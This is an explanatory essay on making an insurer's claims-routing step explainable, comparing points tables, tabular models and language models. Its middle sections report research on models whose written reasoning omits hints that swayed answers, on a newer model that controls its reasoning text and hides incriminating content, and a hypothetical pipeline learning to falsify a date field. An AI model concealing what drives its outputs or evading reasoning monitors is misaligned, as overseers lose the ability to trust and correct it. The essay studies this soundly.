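A new category is harder for a points table to handle. If the insurer starts to cover leaks from heat pumps, a cause of loss missing from all its past claims, a table with no row for heat pumps adds no points for that cause. A language model can apply general knowledge of plumbing to a report of such a leak, although it has no information about this insurer's experience with these claims.

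Some statistical software handles new categories badly. BeyondArena had to modify existing programs to work properly with categories absent from the training data. TALENT's software by default replaces categories with evenly spaced numbers between −1 and 1. With three causes of loss, the numbers are −1, 0 and 1. Adding a fourth cause and renumbering changes them to −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. An additive model that still uses its old curve would then read the wrong height for one or two of the original three causes, depending on where the new one falls in the order. The insurer can avoid this by giving each cause its own entry in the table.

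### When the population shifts

The claims may also change while the fields stay the same. Most benchmarks don't measure the effect of such a change, because they draw their test cases at random from the same data as the training cases. *Beyond IID* illustrates the problem with two people who use the same fraud records. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random test is fair for her. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions, so he should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random test would overstate the performance of any model that exploits patterns specific to one period.

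Step 4 is in the second position, so TabArena's results may be too favourable for the claims pipeline. BeyondArena's tests are closer to the pipeline's conditions. According to *Beyond Foundation Models*, 21 of BeyondArena's 142 datasets test on later cases, and 18 test on groups that were absent from training, such as a new hospital. The other 103 still test on randomly chosen cases.

Tabular foundation models remained competitive on later cases when the table had at most 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks did better on new groups. The method that leads on TabArena may therefore not be the right one for an insurer about to enter a new country.

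The study tested 11 methods, none of them additive models. Its linear models did poorly overall. On the current BeyondArena leaderboard, Cheng and colleagues report an improvability of 29.0% for the linear model and 17.4% for LightGBM. This gap of about 12 points is smaller than the 17-point gap on TabArena, but the two benchmarks differ in many ways, so changing populations may not be the reason.

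Dimitriadis and colleagues tested additive models more directly. In each of 40 regression datasets, they used a search program to find a connected region in the middle of the data that models would struggle to predict without having seen it. They removed this region from the training data and tested the models on it. Both their additive model and LightGBM became less accurate, but the additive model lost significantly less accuracy (p = 0.006).

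This could happen, for example, if an insurer has many past claims below £3,000 and above £5,000 but none in between. A smooth curve connects the two groups, so a £4,000 claim gets a score about halfway between them. A tree has to jump from one level to the other at some arbitrary sum. If the real risk rises gradually, the curve's score will be closer to it.

The result may not apply to other readable models, such as a points table, which has large steps where an EBM's curves usually have many small ones. The search program also created gaps in the middle of the data rather than a new population at the edge, such as claims larger than any before. And the test kept the relationship between the inputs and the outcome the same. If that relationship changes, for example because fraudsters learn to forge receipts, a smooth curve will be as wrong as a jagged one.

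### What rebuilding costs

Computing time is a small part of what it takes to rebuild a readable step. An agent can build a tree in minutes, and so can the slower conventional tree algorithms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods that search for very sparse models took significantly longer to train than other readable methods, but this should rarely matter for a table with five fields.

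Labeling takes far more time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the insurer needs 1,000 new claims with reliable outcomes and a handler takes 20 minutes to decide each one. The handler would need 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. The insurer also has to wait for the claims to arrive, and some frauds come to light only after a year.

A language-model step needs fewer labels because it needs no fitting. The insurer can add a sentence about heat pumps to the prompt on the day it starts to cover them. But it still needs labelled claims to test the new prompt, and labelling 300 claims at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. The saving in labels is largest in the first weeks after a change, when hardly any labelled claims exist.

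A tabular foundation model falls between a points score and a general language model in flexibility. It uses labelled claims as examples for its predictions, so the insurer can add new ones without retraining it. TabPFN-3.5 takes about 1.8 seconds per 1,000 rows to prepare. This kind of model uses almost no computing, but it needs the same labelled outcomes as a points score, and nobody can read how it reaches a prediction.

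### Running cost and delay

A points table takes practically no computing time to run. TabPFN-3.5 takes 0.44 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, according to its technical report. At that rate, 200,000 claims would take 88 seconds. The rate applies to large batches, though, and a claim that arrives on its own may take much longer than 0.44 milliseconds, because the model also has to process the labelled examples unless the software has stored the results of that step.

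Other tabular foundation models need more compute. TabDPT looks up similar cases for every prediction. BeyondArena ran it only on tables of up to 100,000 rows and calculated that a million-row table would have required eight million passes through the network.

The price of a language-model step depends mostly on how much text the model produces. In the earlier example of stored text, the prompt costs as much as 750 full-price input tokens. At invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a claim costs $0.00095 if the model answers in 40 tokens. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to $0.00595.

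| Cases a year | Short answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 claims | $190 | $1,190 |
| 1 billion card payments | $950,000 | $5.95 million |

At these prices, the home insurer should ignore the running cost of step 4 and choose by accuracy and explainability. A card network has to consider the running cost, and it also has a stricter time limit. If the model produces 100 tokens a second, the version with written reasoning takes over ten seconds, which a customer at a till will notice but a home insurance claimant will not.

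### Letting the points score decide the clear claims

An insurer can use both kinds of model for the same step. In deferral, one model decides the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to another model or a person. If the points score decides a share c of the claims with error e1, and a language model decides the rest with error e2, then

total error = c × e1 + (1 − c) × e2.

The following numbers are invented. The insurer has 10,000 past claims for which it knows the correct route. It measures the certainty of each routing decision by how many points the claim's score would have to change to alter the route. A claim that scores 0 is clear because it would need three more points to go to a handler, while a claim that scores 2 is close because it would need only one.

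| Claims | Number | Points score wrong | Language model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (three points or more) | 6,000 | 240 (4%) | 300 (5%) |
| Fairly clear (two points) | 2,500 | 440 (17.6%) | 250 (10%) |
| Close (one point) | 1,500 | 520 (34.7%) | 350 (23.3%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 (12%) | 900 (9%) |

With a strict threshold, the points score decides only the clear claims. Then c is 0.60 and e1 is 4%. The language model decides the other 4,000 and gets 250 + 350 = 600 of them wrong, so e2 is 15%. The total error is

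0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 15% = 8.4%.

Using the two models together is better than using either alone, although the points score is the weaker of the two overall. The burst hose scores 7 and goes to the language model because it would go to a handler if it scored two points lower.

With a looser threshold, the points score also decides the fairly clear claims. Now c is 0.85, and e1 is 680 / 8,500, or 8%. The language model decides only the 1,500 close claims, with an e2 of 23.3%. The total error is

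0.85 × 8% + 0.15 × 23.3% = 10.3%.

The mixture is still better than the points score alone, but worse than the language model alone. On the 2,500 extra claims, the points score makes 440 mistakes where the language model would have made 250.

The mixture makes fewer mistakes than the language model alone only if the points score is more accurate than the language model on the claims it keeps. It makes fewer mistakes than the points score alone only if the language model is the more accurate of the two on the claims passed to it. The models' overall error rates don't show whether either condition holds.

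Using the language model's overall error rate for e2 can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the insurer measures e1 correctly but sets e2 to the overall rate of 9%. For the looser threshold, it calculates an error of 0.85 × 8% + 0.15 × 9% = 8.2% and concludes that the mixture beats the language model alone. The true figure is 10.3%, because the deferred claims are the hardest ones and the language model's error rate on them is higher than 9%.

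The strict mixture's advantage over the language model is 0.6 percentage points, which is only three claims in a test of 500. The insurer needs thousands of labelled claims to confirm a difference that small. It should also choose the threshold on one set of claims and measure the error on another.

The insurer may still prefer a mixture that is no more accurate than the language model alone. With the strict threshold, 60% of claimants can get the exact list of points behind their result, and the insurer pays for 60% fewer model calls. With the looser one, 85% can get the list, but the error rate is 1.3 percentage points higher than with the language model alone. The trade-off was similar in the experiment that combined phrase weights with BERT, where letting the simple model handle half of the texts reduced accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

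Deferral also depends on the points score's errors falling near the cutoff, and fraud can move them away from it. A dishonest claimant on an older policy who asks for £1,500 without receipts scores 2, which is close enough to the cutoff to send the claim to the language model. If he forges the receipts, he scores 0. His claim then counts as one of the clearest, and the system pays it without sending his letter to the language model. Only random checks on the clear claims would catch this.

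## How far a language model's step can be explained

When the burst hose claim passes from the points score to a language model, the claimant no longer gets a list of points. That list gave the exact reasons for her score of 7 and showed what would have changed it. Any one of an older policy, a smaller claim or receipts would have lowered her score to 4 or 5 and sent her claim to a handler. For immediate payment, she would have needed an older policy and either receipts or a smaller claim.

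The language model gives her a 7 and one sentence. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) states the usual view that language models remain black boxes. An insurer can still try to explain the 7 by reading the text the model wrote before it, questioning the model, or looking inside the network. Some of these methods are useful, but none yet gives reasons as exact as those from the points table.

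### Planting a cue

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating this text as an explanation. It found that about a quarter of the papers it examined presented written reasoning as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 38% (16 of 42).

Nobody can compare the text with the computation directly, because nobody can read the computation. Researchers instead add a cue whose influence they can detect from the answers alone:

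1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint very probably caused the switch. Reasoning that argues for C purely on its merits has then left out a real cause. The faithfulness rate is

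cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer.

If the hint changes 30 out of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%. The rate excludes the 70 unchanged answers.

Anthropic ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It added six types of hint to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

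Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions from the same two tests. One of his six hints only moved the target answer to the top of the list. The other five, which were written, changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained very little of the difference. The type of hint mattered a lot:

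| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Young's 69.7% does not show that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints since Anthropic's study. He got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name. As possible reasons, he suggests more explicit hints, a broader test for an acknowledgement, and changes to the model. His overall rate also rose from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same cases when he replaced his main judge, a single language model, with a combination of keyword rules and three other models.

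An insurer therefore can't apply a rate from either study to step 4, but it can run the same experiment on its own letters. It could take 200 past claims, add spelling mistakes to a copy of each letter, and score both versions several times. If the misspelled copies score higher on average, spelling affects the score, whether or not the written reasoning mentions it. This method only finds influences that somebody thought to test, while a person who reads the points table can see every condition that affects the score.

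### The reasoning and the reply

A reasoning model produces its reasoning, which a pipeline may store or discard, and then a reply. In the claims pipeline, the reply is the number and the one-sentence reason. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) checked the reasoning and the reply separately for the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it, all from the same experiment.

| Where keywords for the hint appeared | Share of cases |
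|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 93% of the reasoning texts contained a keyword, but none of the 819 replies did. Keywords are a crude measure, because a long text is more likely than a short one to contain keywords such as "source" and "evaluation" by chance. That probably exaggerates the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

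An insurer that keeps only the number and the one-sentence reason may therefore be discarding the more informative text, the reasoning. It should store the reasoning in the trace, and a handler answering a complaint should read it before relying on that sentence.

Written reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted a cue, although this seems to happen less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes cases in which a model reached its answer through a plainly illogical step and presented it as sound. The researchers then had the same models judge their own reasoning in a new session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 questions where people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. If an insurer had its scoring model check the model's own reasoning, with similar results, it would get far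 more false alarms than bad explanations.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to get the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by altering reasoning that had led to a correct answer. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If the model still reached the correct answer, the altered step had not determined the result. If the answer became wrong, the model had usually followed the error.

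They ran the main experiment on Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google:

| Test | Accuracy without tampering | Wrong answers after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The three tests did not all use the same kinds of error, which could have explained the pattern, so Jia and Mu put false numbers into multi-step arithmetic from the hardest test. The share of wrong answers rose to 64.5%, about 16 times the share for school arithmetic. A Llama model of similar size showed the same trend. A small DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason followed fewer errors overall, and difficulty affected it less.

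Dhoot reports in a post on the forum LessWrong that, across 11 models, unacknowledged use of a hint was well above the baseline when the hint was simple, but close to the baseline when using it required a calculation. When a model has to work through a hint, it generally does so in its written reasoning, where a reader can see it.

Both results are awkward for step 4. "The letter is badly spelled" is a simple cue that requires no calculation, so it is the kind of influence the written reasoning is most likely to omit. The text is more likely to include the small calculation from two dates that shows the policy was 40 days old, but code can do that anyway. The reasoning should be most useful on claims that are hard for the model, such as those where it must compare the plumber's invoice with three conflicting accounts of the leak. A handler can then follow the comparison and may find where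 it went wrong.

Jia and Mu measured whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reports everything that influenced the answer. Poor spelling might lead a model to write a suspicious account of a claim and then give the claim a 7 based on that account. Tampering with the account would change the score, so the account would pass their test even if it never mentioned the spelling. Their models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Tasks that are hard for models of that size may be easy for a larger one, which may then depend less on its written reasoning.

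### Newer models may explain less

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, people can learn less about the model's behaviour from its written reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from adversarial tests. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In some tests of the next version, people could learn even less from the written reasoning, according to an OpenAI summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

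These results make it riskier to assume that a model doesn't control what its reasoning text reveals. They do not show that Astra gives worse reasons for a 7, because scoring a claim is not an adversarial test. Suppose the insurer's prompt includes the sentence "Never refer to the claimant's spelling." A model with good control over its reasoning text will leave the spelling out, but the spelling may still affect the score. If it does, the instruction will have removed the evidence of the problem the insurer wanted to prevent.

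In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026) studied the causes of such changes. They measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well models can control what they write. Better initial training and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The team calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

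This fits the results on difficulty, because as models get better at answering without written reasoning, more tasks become easy for them and the written reasoning constrains the answer less. Changes in architecture could speed this up. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra used looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

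An insurer that relies on written reasoning should repeat its spelling test whenever it changes the model, because a new version may score claims more accurately but explain them less well.

### Questioning the model

A claims handler who doubts a colleague's score can ask the colleague about it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose building on language models' ability to answer such questions. In agentic interpretability, the model takes an active part in a multi-turn conversation, tracks what the user already understands, and adapts its explanations to that. The user gradually comes to understand better how the model behaves. The paper compares the model to a teacher who measures success by what the student has understood.

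A new handler might learn from such a conversation that the model treats a recent policy as a stronger warning sign when the claimant has also lost the receipts. If she confused the excess with the policy limit, the model could explain the difference before continuing. Neither a printed points table nor a fixed one-sentence reason can do this.

Kim and colleagues accept that the method may sacrifice completeness for interaction. A conversation can miss important behaviour, particularly if the model is uncooperative or deceptive, so they recommend inspecting the network directly in high-stakes, safety-critical uses. They respond to the objection that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine by noting that the model can write a summary report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. An appeals panel could read it, but the report would probably omit whatever the conversation missed.

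The proposal is also hard to test. The user's replies are part of the method, so two handlers who ask about the same claim will have different conversations and may form different beliefs. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people in some tests, while still measuring whether the method helps real users with a real task, such as finding faults faster. Their examples are hypothetical, and they report no experiment.

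The handler can test a model's prediction about its own scoring by rerunning the step. Suppose she asks what the score would have been if the claimant had sent receipts, and the model outputs 4. That answer is also generated text, and it may differ from the score the model would actually give. To check, she can add the receipts to the file and run step 4 ten times. If the score is 4 in nine of those runs, she knows how the receipts would have changed the score, though she still cannot see why.

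The points table shows what would change the result, and the closest a language model comes to this is rerunning the step with changed facts. Testing every combination of two versions of each of the five facts takes 2⁵ = 32 versions of the file. Running each version ten times takes 320 calls, which would cost about $0.30 at the invented price of $0.00095 per short answer. The insurer could afford this for every complaint.

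The points table gives the answers to the same 32 questions without any runs, and it has no other inputs. The language model's input also includes the letter, so a combination of wording, tone and spelling outside the 32 versions may have made the difference between a 5 and a 7. The handler can truthfully tell the claimant that receipts would have lowered her score, but not that nothing else about the letter counted against her.

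### Reading the internals of an ordinary model

Text and test runs only show what goes into a network and what comes out. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it calculates in between. A common tool is a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict something from those numbers.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B to predict each model's final answer from its activations at any point in its reasoning. For comparison, they used another language model to check whether the unfinished reasoning had reached an answer yet.

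On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the final answer near the start, long before a reader of the text could. The model then went on producing what looked like deliberation. On the harder GPQA questions, the probe and the reader gained accuracy at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227.

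This supports Jia and Mu's result with much larger models and a different method. If the burst hose is an easy case, the language model's score of 7 may have been fixed before it wrote any reasons. The reasons the handler reads could still be correct, but they would not have determined the score.

Boppana and colleagues also found that passages where a model backtracks or reconsiders occur almost only in responses where the probe shows a large shift in the expected answer. These passages seem to reflect real uncertainty. Even without access to the activations, an insurer could send a claim to a person when the written reasoning changes direction.

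However, a probe does not explain the score. It can show that an answer of 7 was predictable early on, but not whether the receipts, the sum or the spelling led to it. Even a perfect probe for "poor spelling" would show only that the activations contain this information, not that the model uses it to score the claim.

### A layer of named concepts

Some researchers want to avoid these problems by building networks that people can inspect from the start. A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, puts a layer of named concepts between the input and the output. One part of the network reads the input x and estimates how strongly each concept applies. A second part calculates the result y from those estimates alone:

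x → concepts → y.

In the original design, the second part is a weighted sum. For step 4, the network might take the claimant's letter and produce values for "damage does not fit the cause", "account contradicts itself" and "loss has sentimental value", which the second part would multiply by fixed weights and add up to give a score. The claimant could learn exactly how much each concept added, and what her score would have been if the first concept had not applied, but not how the network produced the concept values from her letter. Someone also has to label each training letter with its concepts and its correct score.

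A short list of concepts will miss some of what matters in a letter. Later versions therefore add a channel of unlabelled concepts that the network learns for itself. This preserves more information, but people can no longer read everything that passes through the layer.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea to a general language model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The company first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, and trained a program to label text with them. It then placed a concept layer between the main network and the part that chooses the next token. The score that Steerling-8B gives each possible token is an exact sum:

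token score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

Suppose the model is about to write "7". In an invented breakdown, the concept "insurance fraud" adds 1.1 to that token's score, "missing documents" 0.8, "water damage" 0.2, unknown concepts 1.4 and the remainder 0.3, for a total of 3.8. This breakdown is faithful because the model adds up these numbers to choose the token, whereas a written reason may not reflect how the model chose it. But 1.7 of the 3.8 isn't attributed to any named concept. The breakdown also doesn't explain why the network associated the claimant's letter with fraud. That depends on the layers below, which nobody can read like a points table.

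Guide Labs offers two further kinds of explanation. Its model, Steerling-8B, can rank the input words by how much the output changes when each is removed. Removing words usually causes problems for an ordinary language model, which has rarely been trained on text with gaps, but Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked words. The model can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output. In the claims pipeline, the ranking might show that "no receipts" mattered more than "sofa", which is useful but much less exact than "2 points out of 7".

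Staff can also turn a concept up or down and see how the output changes. If the insurer suppresses "insurance fraud" and the score falls to 4, it learns that the concept was raising the score. The claimant can't act on this, because she can send in receipts but can't adjust the model's concepts. To find out how receipts would change the score, the insurer has to run the model on the new file, as with any other language model.

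Guide Labs reports a fairly small loss of capability. It trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison mixes the effect of the concept layer with that of less training. In a better test, the company trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer made the models slightly worse by the same amount at every scale, and the company's measures of interpretability improved as the models grew.

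The developer made all these measurements itself and chose the measures of interpretability. An insurer would want an independent team to check at least whether the concepts mean what their names suggest in letters about burst hoses. The team could collect 200 letters in which "insurance fraud" made a large contribution, have experienced handlers read them without seeing the scores, and count how many show any sign of fraud. If "insurance fraud" responded to any angry letter about money, the explanation would be wrong even though the sum was still exact.

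Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, about the size NVIDIA's researchers recommend for narrow steps, so its scale need not rule it out for step 4. The comparison with similar-sized models does not show how well it would handle the letter about the cassettes relative to the largest models. For a single scoring step, the insurer can get much of the benefit without a special network by prompting any language model to judge five named concepts separately, then adding up the judgments with a points table.

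### Networks with few connections

A concept layer makes the last stage of the computation readable. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) addresses the earlier stages. In an ordinary network, almost every unit is connected to many others, so its role is hard to isolate. OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the connections have a weight of zero, so each unit has only a few active connections. For a given task, the researchers then removed every part of the model that the task didn't require and studied the small circuit that remained.

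They could follow some of these circuits from input to output. In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can trace which units detect the opening mark and how that information reaches the end of the text, which is much closer to a readable mechanism than a probe or a list of concepts.

OpenAI reported that making the connections sparser reduced capability at a given size. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, around a hundredth of the size of Steerling-8B. Models that small could not reliably read a claimant's letter. The tasks were also simple, and the researchers had designed them for the purpose. The right closing mark depends on one earlier character,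 whereas the score for the burst hose may depend on anything in the letter. A circuit for step 4 would therefore probably be much larger and take far longer to read than five lines of points.

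## Whether inspectable steps make a sound and inspectable pipeline

Nobody can yet read a circuit for step 4, so an insurer has to check a language model's work from the outside. It can split the work into steps small enough for a person to check one at a time, as the claims pipeline already does. Supporters expect such a pipeline to be more reliable and easier to understand than a single model that does everything. Critics answer that people can understand every part of a system without understanding the whole, and that splitting a task often makes the result worse.

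### Supervising the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, makes the supporters' case. It places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, they divide the task into steps that people can understand, and they supervise each step directly. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the term "factored cognition" for breaking a large piece of reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks.

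Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She could make the question precise, search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on people like her, discard those that weren't, and summarise the rest. She can't check her conclusion against a known answer, so her only reason to trust it is that she reached it in a sensible way. Engineers similarly trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

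Ought gives two reasons for supervising steps. First, for many important tasks, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, data on outcomes is expensive or impossible to get. The insurer has this problem on a small scale, because it may never learn that a claim it paid without question was dishonest. Second, a capable system may learn to do well on an outcome measure without doing what people wanted. If the insurer trained its whole pipeline to reduce payments, the pipeline might send more honest claimants to an investigator, because some of them would drop their claims.

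Training on outcomes can also change what the steps mean. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks appears to model how the game changes after each move. But the developers trained all three together to maximise reward, so the numbers that pass between them need not mean anything to a person. Something similar could happen if the insurer tuned steps 1 and 4 together to improve the final routing. The extraction step might learn to enter a later date of loss whenever a letter looked honest, because that would make the policy look older and so reduce the points. The routing could improve, but the field labelled "date of loss" would contain a wrong date and the claimant's list of points would be false.

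Ought concedes that developers could almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system at once, and that end-to-end systems beat structured ones in vision and language processing. Ought hopes that a system built from clear steps could keep them clear by having one component reject any change that would make another's role less clear. A commenter on Ought's essay doubts that companies under pressure to improve results would keep such a component. The commenter thinks modular systems could win because they are cheaper, since many robots can share one general vision network. The insurer has a similar reason to keep its steps separate, because home, motor and travel claims can all use the same policy lookup.

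### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Critics argue that readable parts don't guarantee a readable whole. An engineer may understand how transistors work, how they make up a processor, and how to write and train a neural network on that processor, and still have no idea how the trained network reaches its answers. Supporters agree, but say that builders can choose to combine readable parts in a readable way. They point to chip factories and the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Critics reply that nobody can give firm guarantees about systems of that size either.

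Another commenter on Ought's essay suspects that a complex hand-written system may even be harder to predict than a trained model. Someone who knows the outcome and environment a model was trained for can often guess how it will behave and fail. They may have less idea how thousands of lines of code will behave.

Six steps are few enough to avoid most of this difficulty, but even a small pipeline can have errors in how its steps fit together. Suppose step 2 returns the start date of the current policy term, as its description says. Step 4 adds 3 points for a policy less than 60 days old, because the insurer wants to look closely at new customers. A customer of twenty years who renewed 40 days ago then gets the 3 points. A reviewer won't find this error by reading either step alone, and has to compare what one step returns with what the other needs. A pipeline of six steps has at most 15 pairs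 to check, but the maximum rises to 1,770 with 60 steps.

Critics also doubt that splitting a task improves the result. Engineers who design a product together have to explain things to one another constantly, because the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser, for example, may be to change the software. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would understand too little of the whole product to notice such solutions. In 2018, programmers tried an extreme form of splitting in which each spent ten minutes on a problem and then handed the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

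Supporters reply that language models lack some human weaknesses. Copies of one model have no rival careers to protect, and a company can work out a careful division of the work once and use it for every copy. Some evidence also suggests that people can check reasoning in pieces. In a later experiment, each participant saw one step of an argument about a film review, but not the review or the other steps. Participants could identify some of the invalid arguments by picking out implausible steps.

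The critics mostly have in mind plans to solve very hard research problems by dividing them up, which would fail if a single part could not be divided. An insurer only has to find out whether its own task splits well. Much of a home claim does, because the start date of a policy has nothing to do with how a hose burst. The task splits badly when finding the important fact requires comparing two documents, as with the plumber's invoice that was dated before the leak.

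### How errors build up

Splitting a task also gives errors more places to occur. If a run is correct only when all n steps are correct, each step is correct with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

chance of a correct run = pⁿ.

Ten steps that are each 95% accurate give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Accuracy of each step | 6 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 8% |
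| 99% | 94% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 99% | 95% |

For 95% of ten-step runs to be correct, each step has to be about 99.5% accurate.

Any step that code performs without error can be left out of this calculation. If language models did all six steps of the claims pipeline with 95% accuracy each, 74% of claims would get through without an error. If code did steps 2 to 5 perfectly, the figure would be 0.95² = 90%, because errors could occur only in steps 1 and 6. Accuracy is therefore a reason to use code, separate from the need to explain decisions. This reason is weaker for step 4, because code can add up a points score correctly and still send a claim to the wrong place.

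The formula is too pessimistic when an error does no harm. If step 1 reads the date of the burst hose one day late, the policy's age comes out as 41 days instead of 40, but the score is still 7.

Checks can prevent many of the remaining errors. Suppose an automatic check after each step catches 80% of wrong outputs and never rejects a correct one. When it catches an error, the program runs the step again, and if the second output also fails the check, the run stops and goes to a person. With 95% accuracy at each attempt, the chance that a step ends up correct is

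0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 98.8%.

Over ten steps, about 89% of runs finish correctly with checks, compared with 60% without them. Another 1.6% go to a person, and about 10% finish with an unnoticed error.

More retries would hardly help, because an error that the check misses never triggers a retry. Even with unlimited retries, only 90% of runs would finish correctly. A better check would help much more. If it caught 99% of errors, 97% of runs would finish correctly with a single retry.

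These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Often it isn't, because the same model is reading the same letter. If the claimant's handwritten 1 looks like a 7, the model will probably misread it twice. If a step that has failed once repeats its mistake 60% of the time, and the check catches the repeated mistake, only 71% of ten-step runs would finish correctly and 22% would go to a person. The insurer can improve the odds by changing something between attempts, such as the model or the scan quality. If it uses a second language model as the check, it should find out whether the two models misread the same letters.

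Errors also tend to cluster on difficult letters. Suppose nine letters in ten are easy, with 99% accuracy at each step, and the tenth is difficult, with 59%. The average accuracy is still 95%, but without any checks, 81% of ten-step runs are correct, compared with 60% if every letter had 95% accuracy at each step. Only about one difficult letter in 200 is processed without an error. An insurer therefore can't calculate its pipeline's reliability from the average accuracy of the steps. It has to run whole claims through the pipeline and count the errors separately for easy and difficult letters.

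### Output contracts in practice

*Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such checks contribute. Its system, also called Forethought, selects the tools an agent should call to fulfil a request and the inputs to give them. Code performs the steps that a programmer can specify in full, and five copies of Gemma 12B, a fairly small language model from Google, perform the rest. Each copy is trained for one narrow operation.

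Every step has an output contract, which can set conditions on the type, value or meaning of the output. In the claims pipeline, a condition on type could require the date of loss to be a valid date, and a condition on value could require that date to appear in the letter. A condition on meaning could require the list of damaged items to include everything the claimant lost. If an output violates its contract, the program retries with a changed input, uses an alternative method, or stops with an error report. The program records the inputs, outputs and checks of every step in a trace.

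In one of the worked examples, a user asks an airline's agent to correct the passenger name on a reservation to James Nguyen. The booking is for Ethan Nguyen. Forethought handles the request like this:

1. A small model splits the request into two tasks, fetching the reservation and updating the name. The contract requires every task to match an available tool.
2. Code sets up a scratchpad, a store of known facts from which no later step can delete an entry.
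3. A small model states that the update depends on the fetched reservation. Code checks that the dependencies don't form a circle, and puts the tasks in order.
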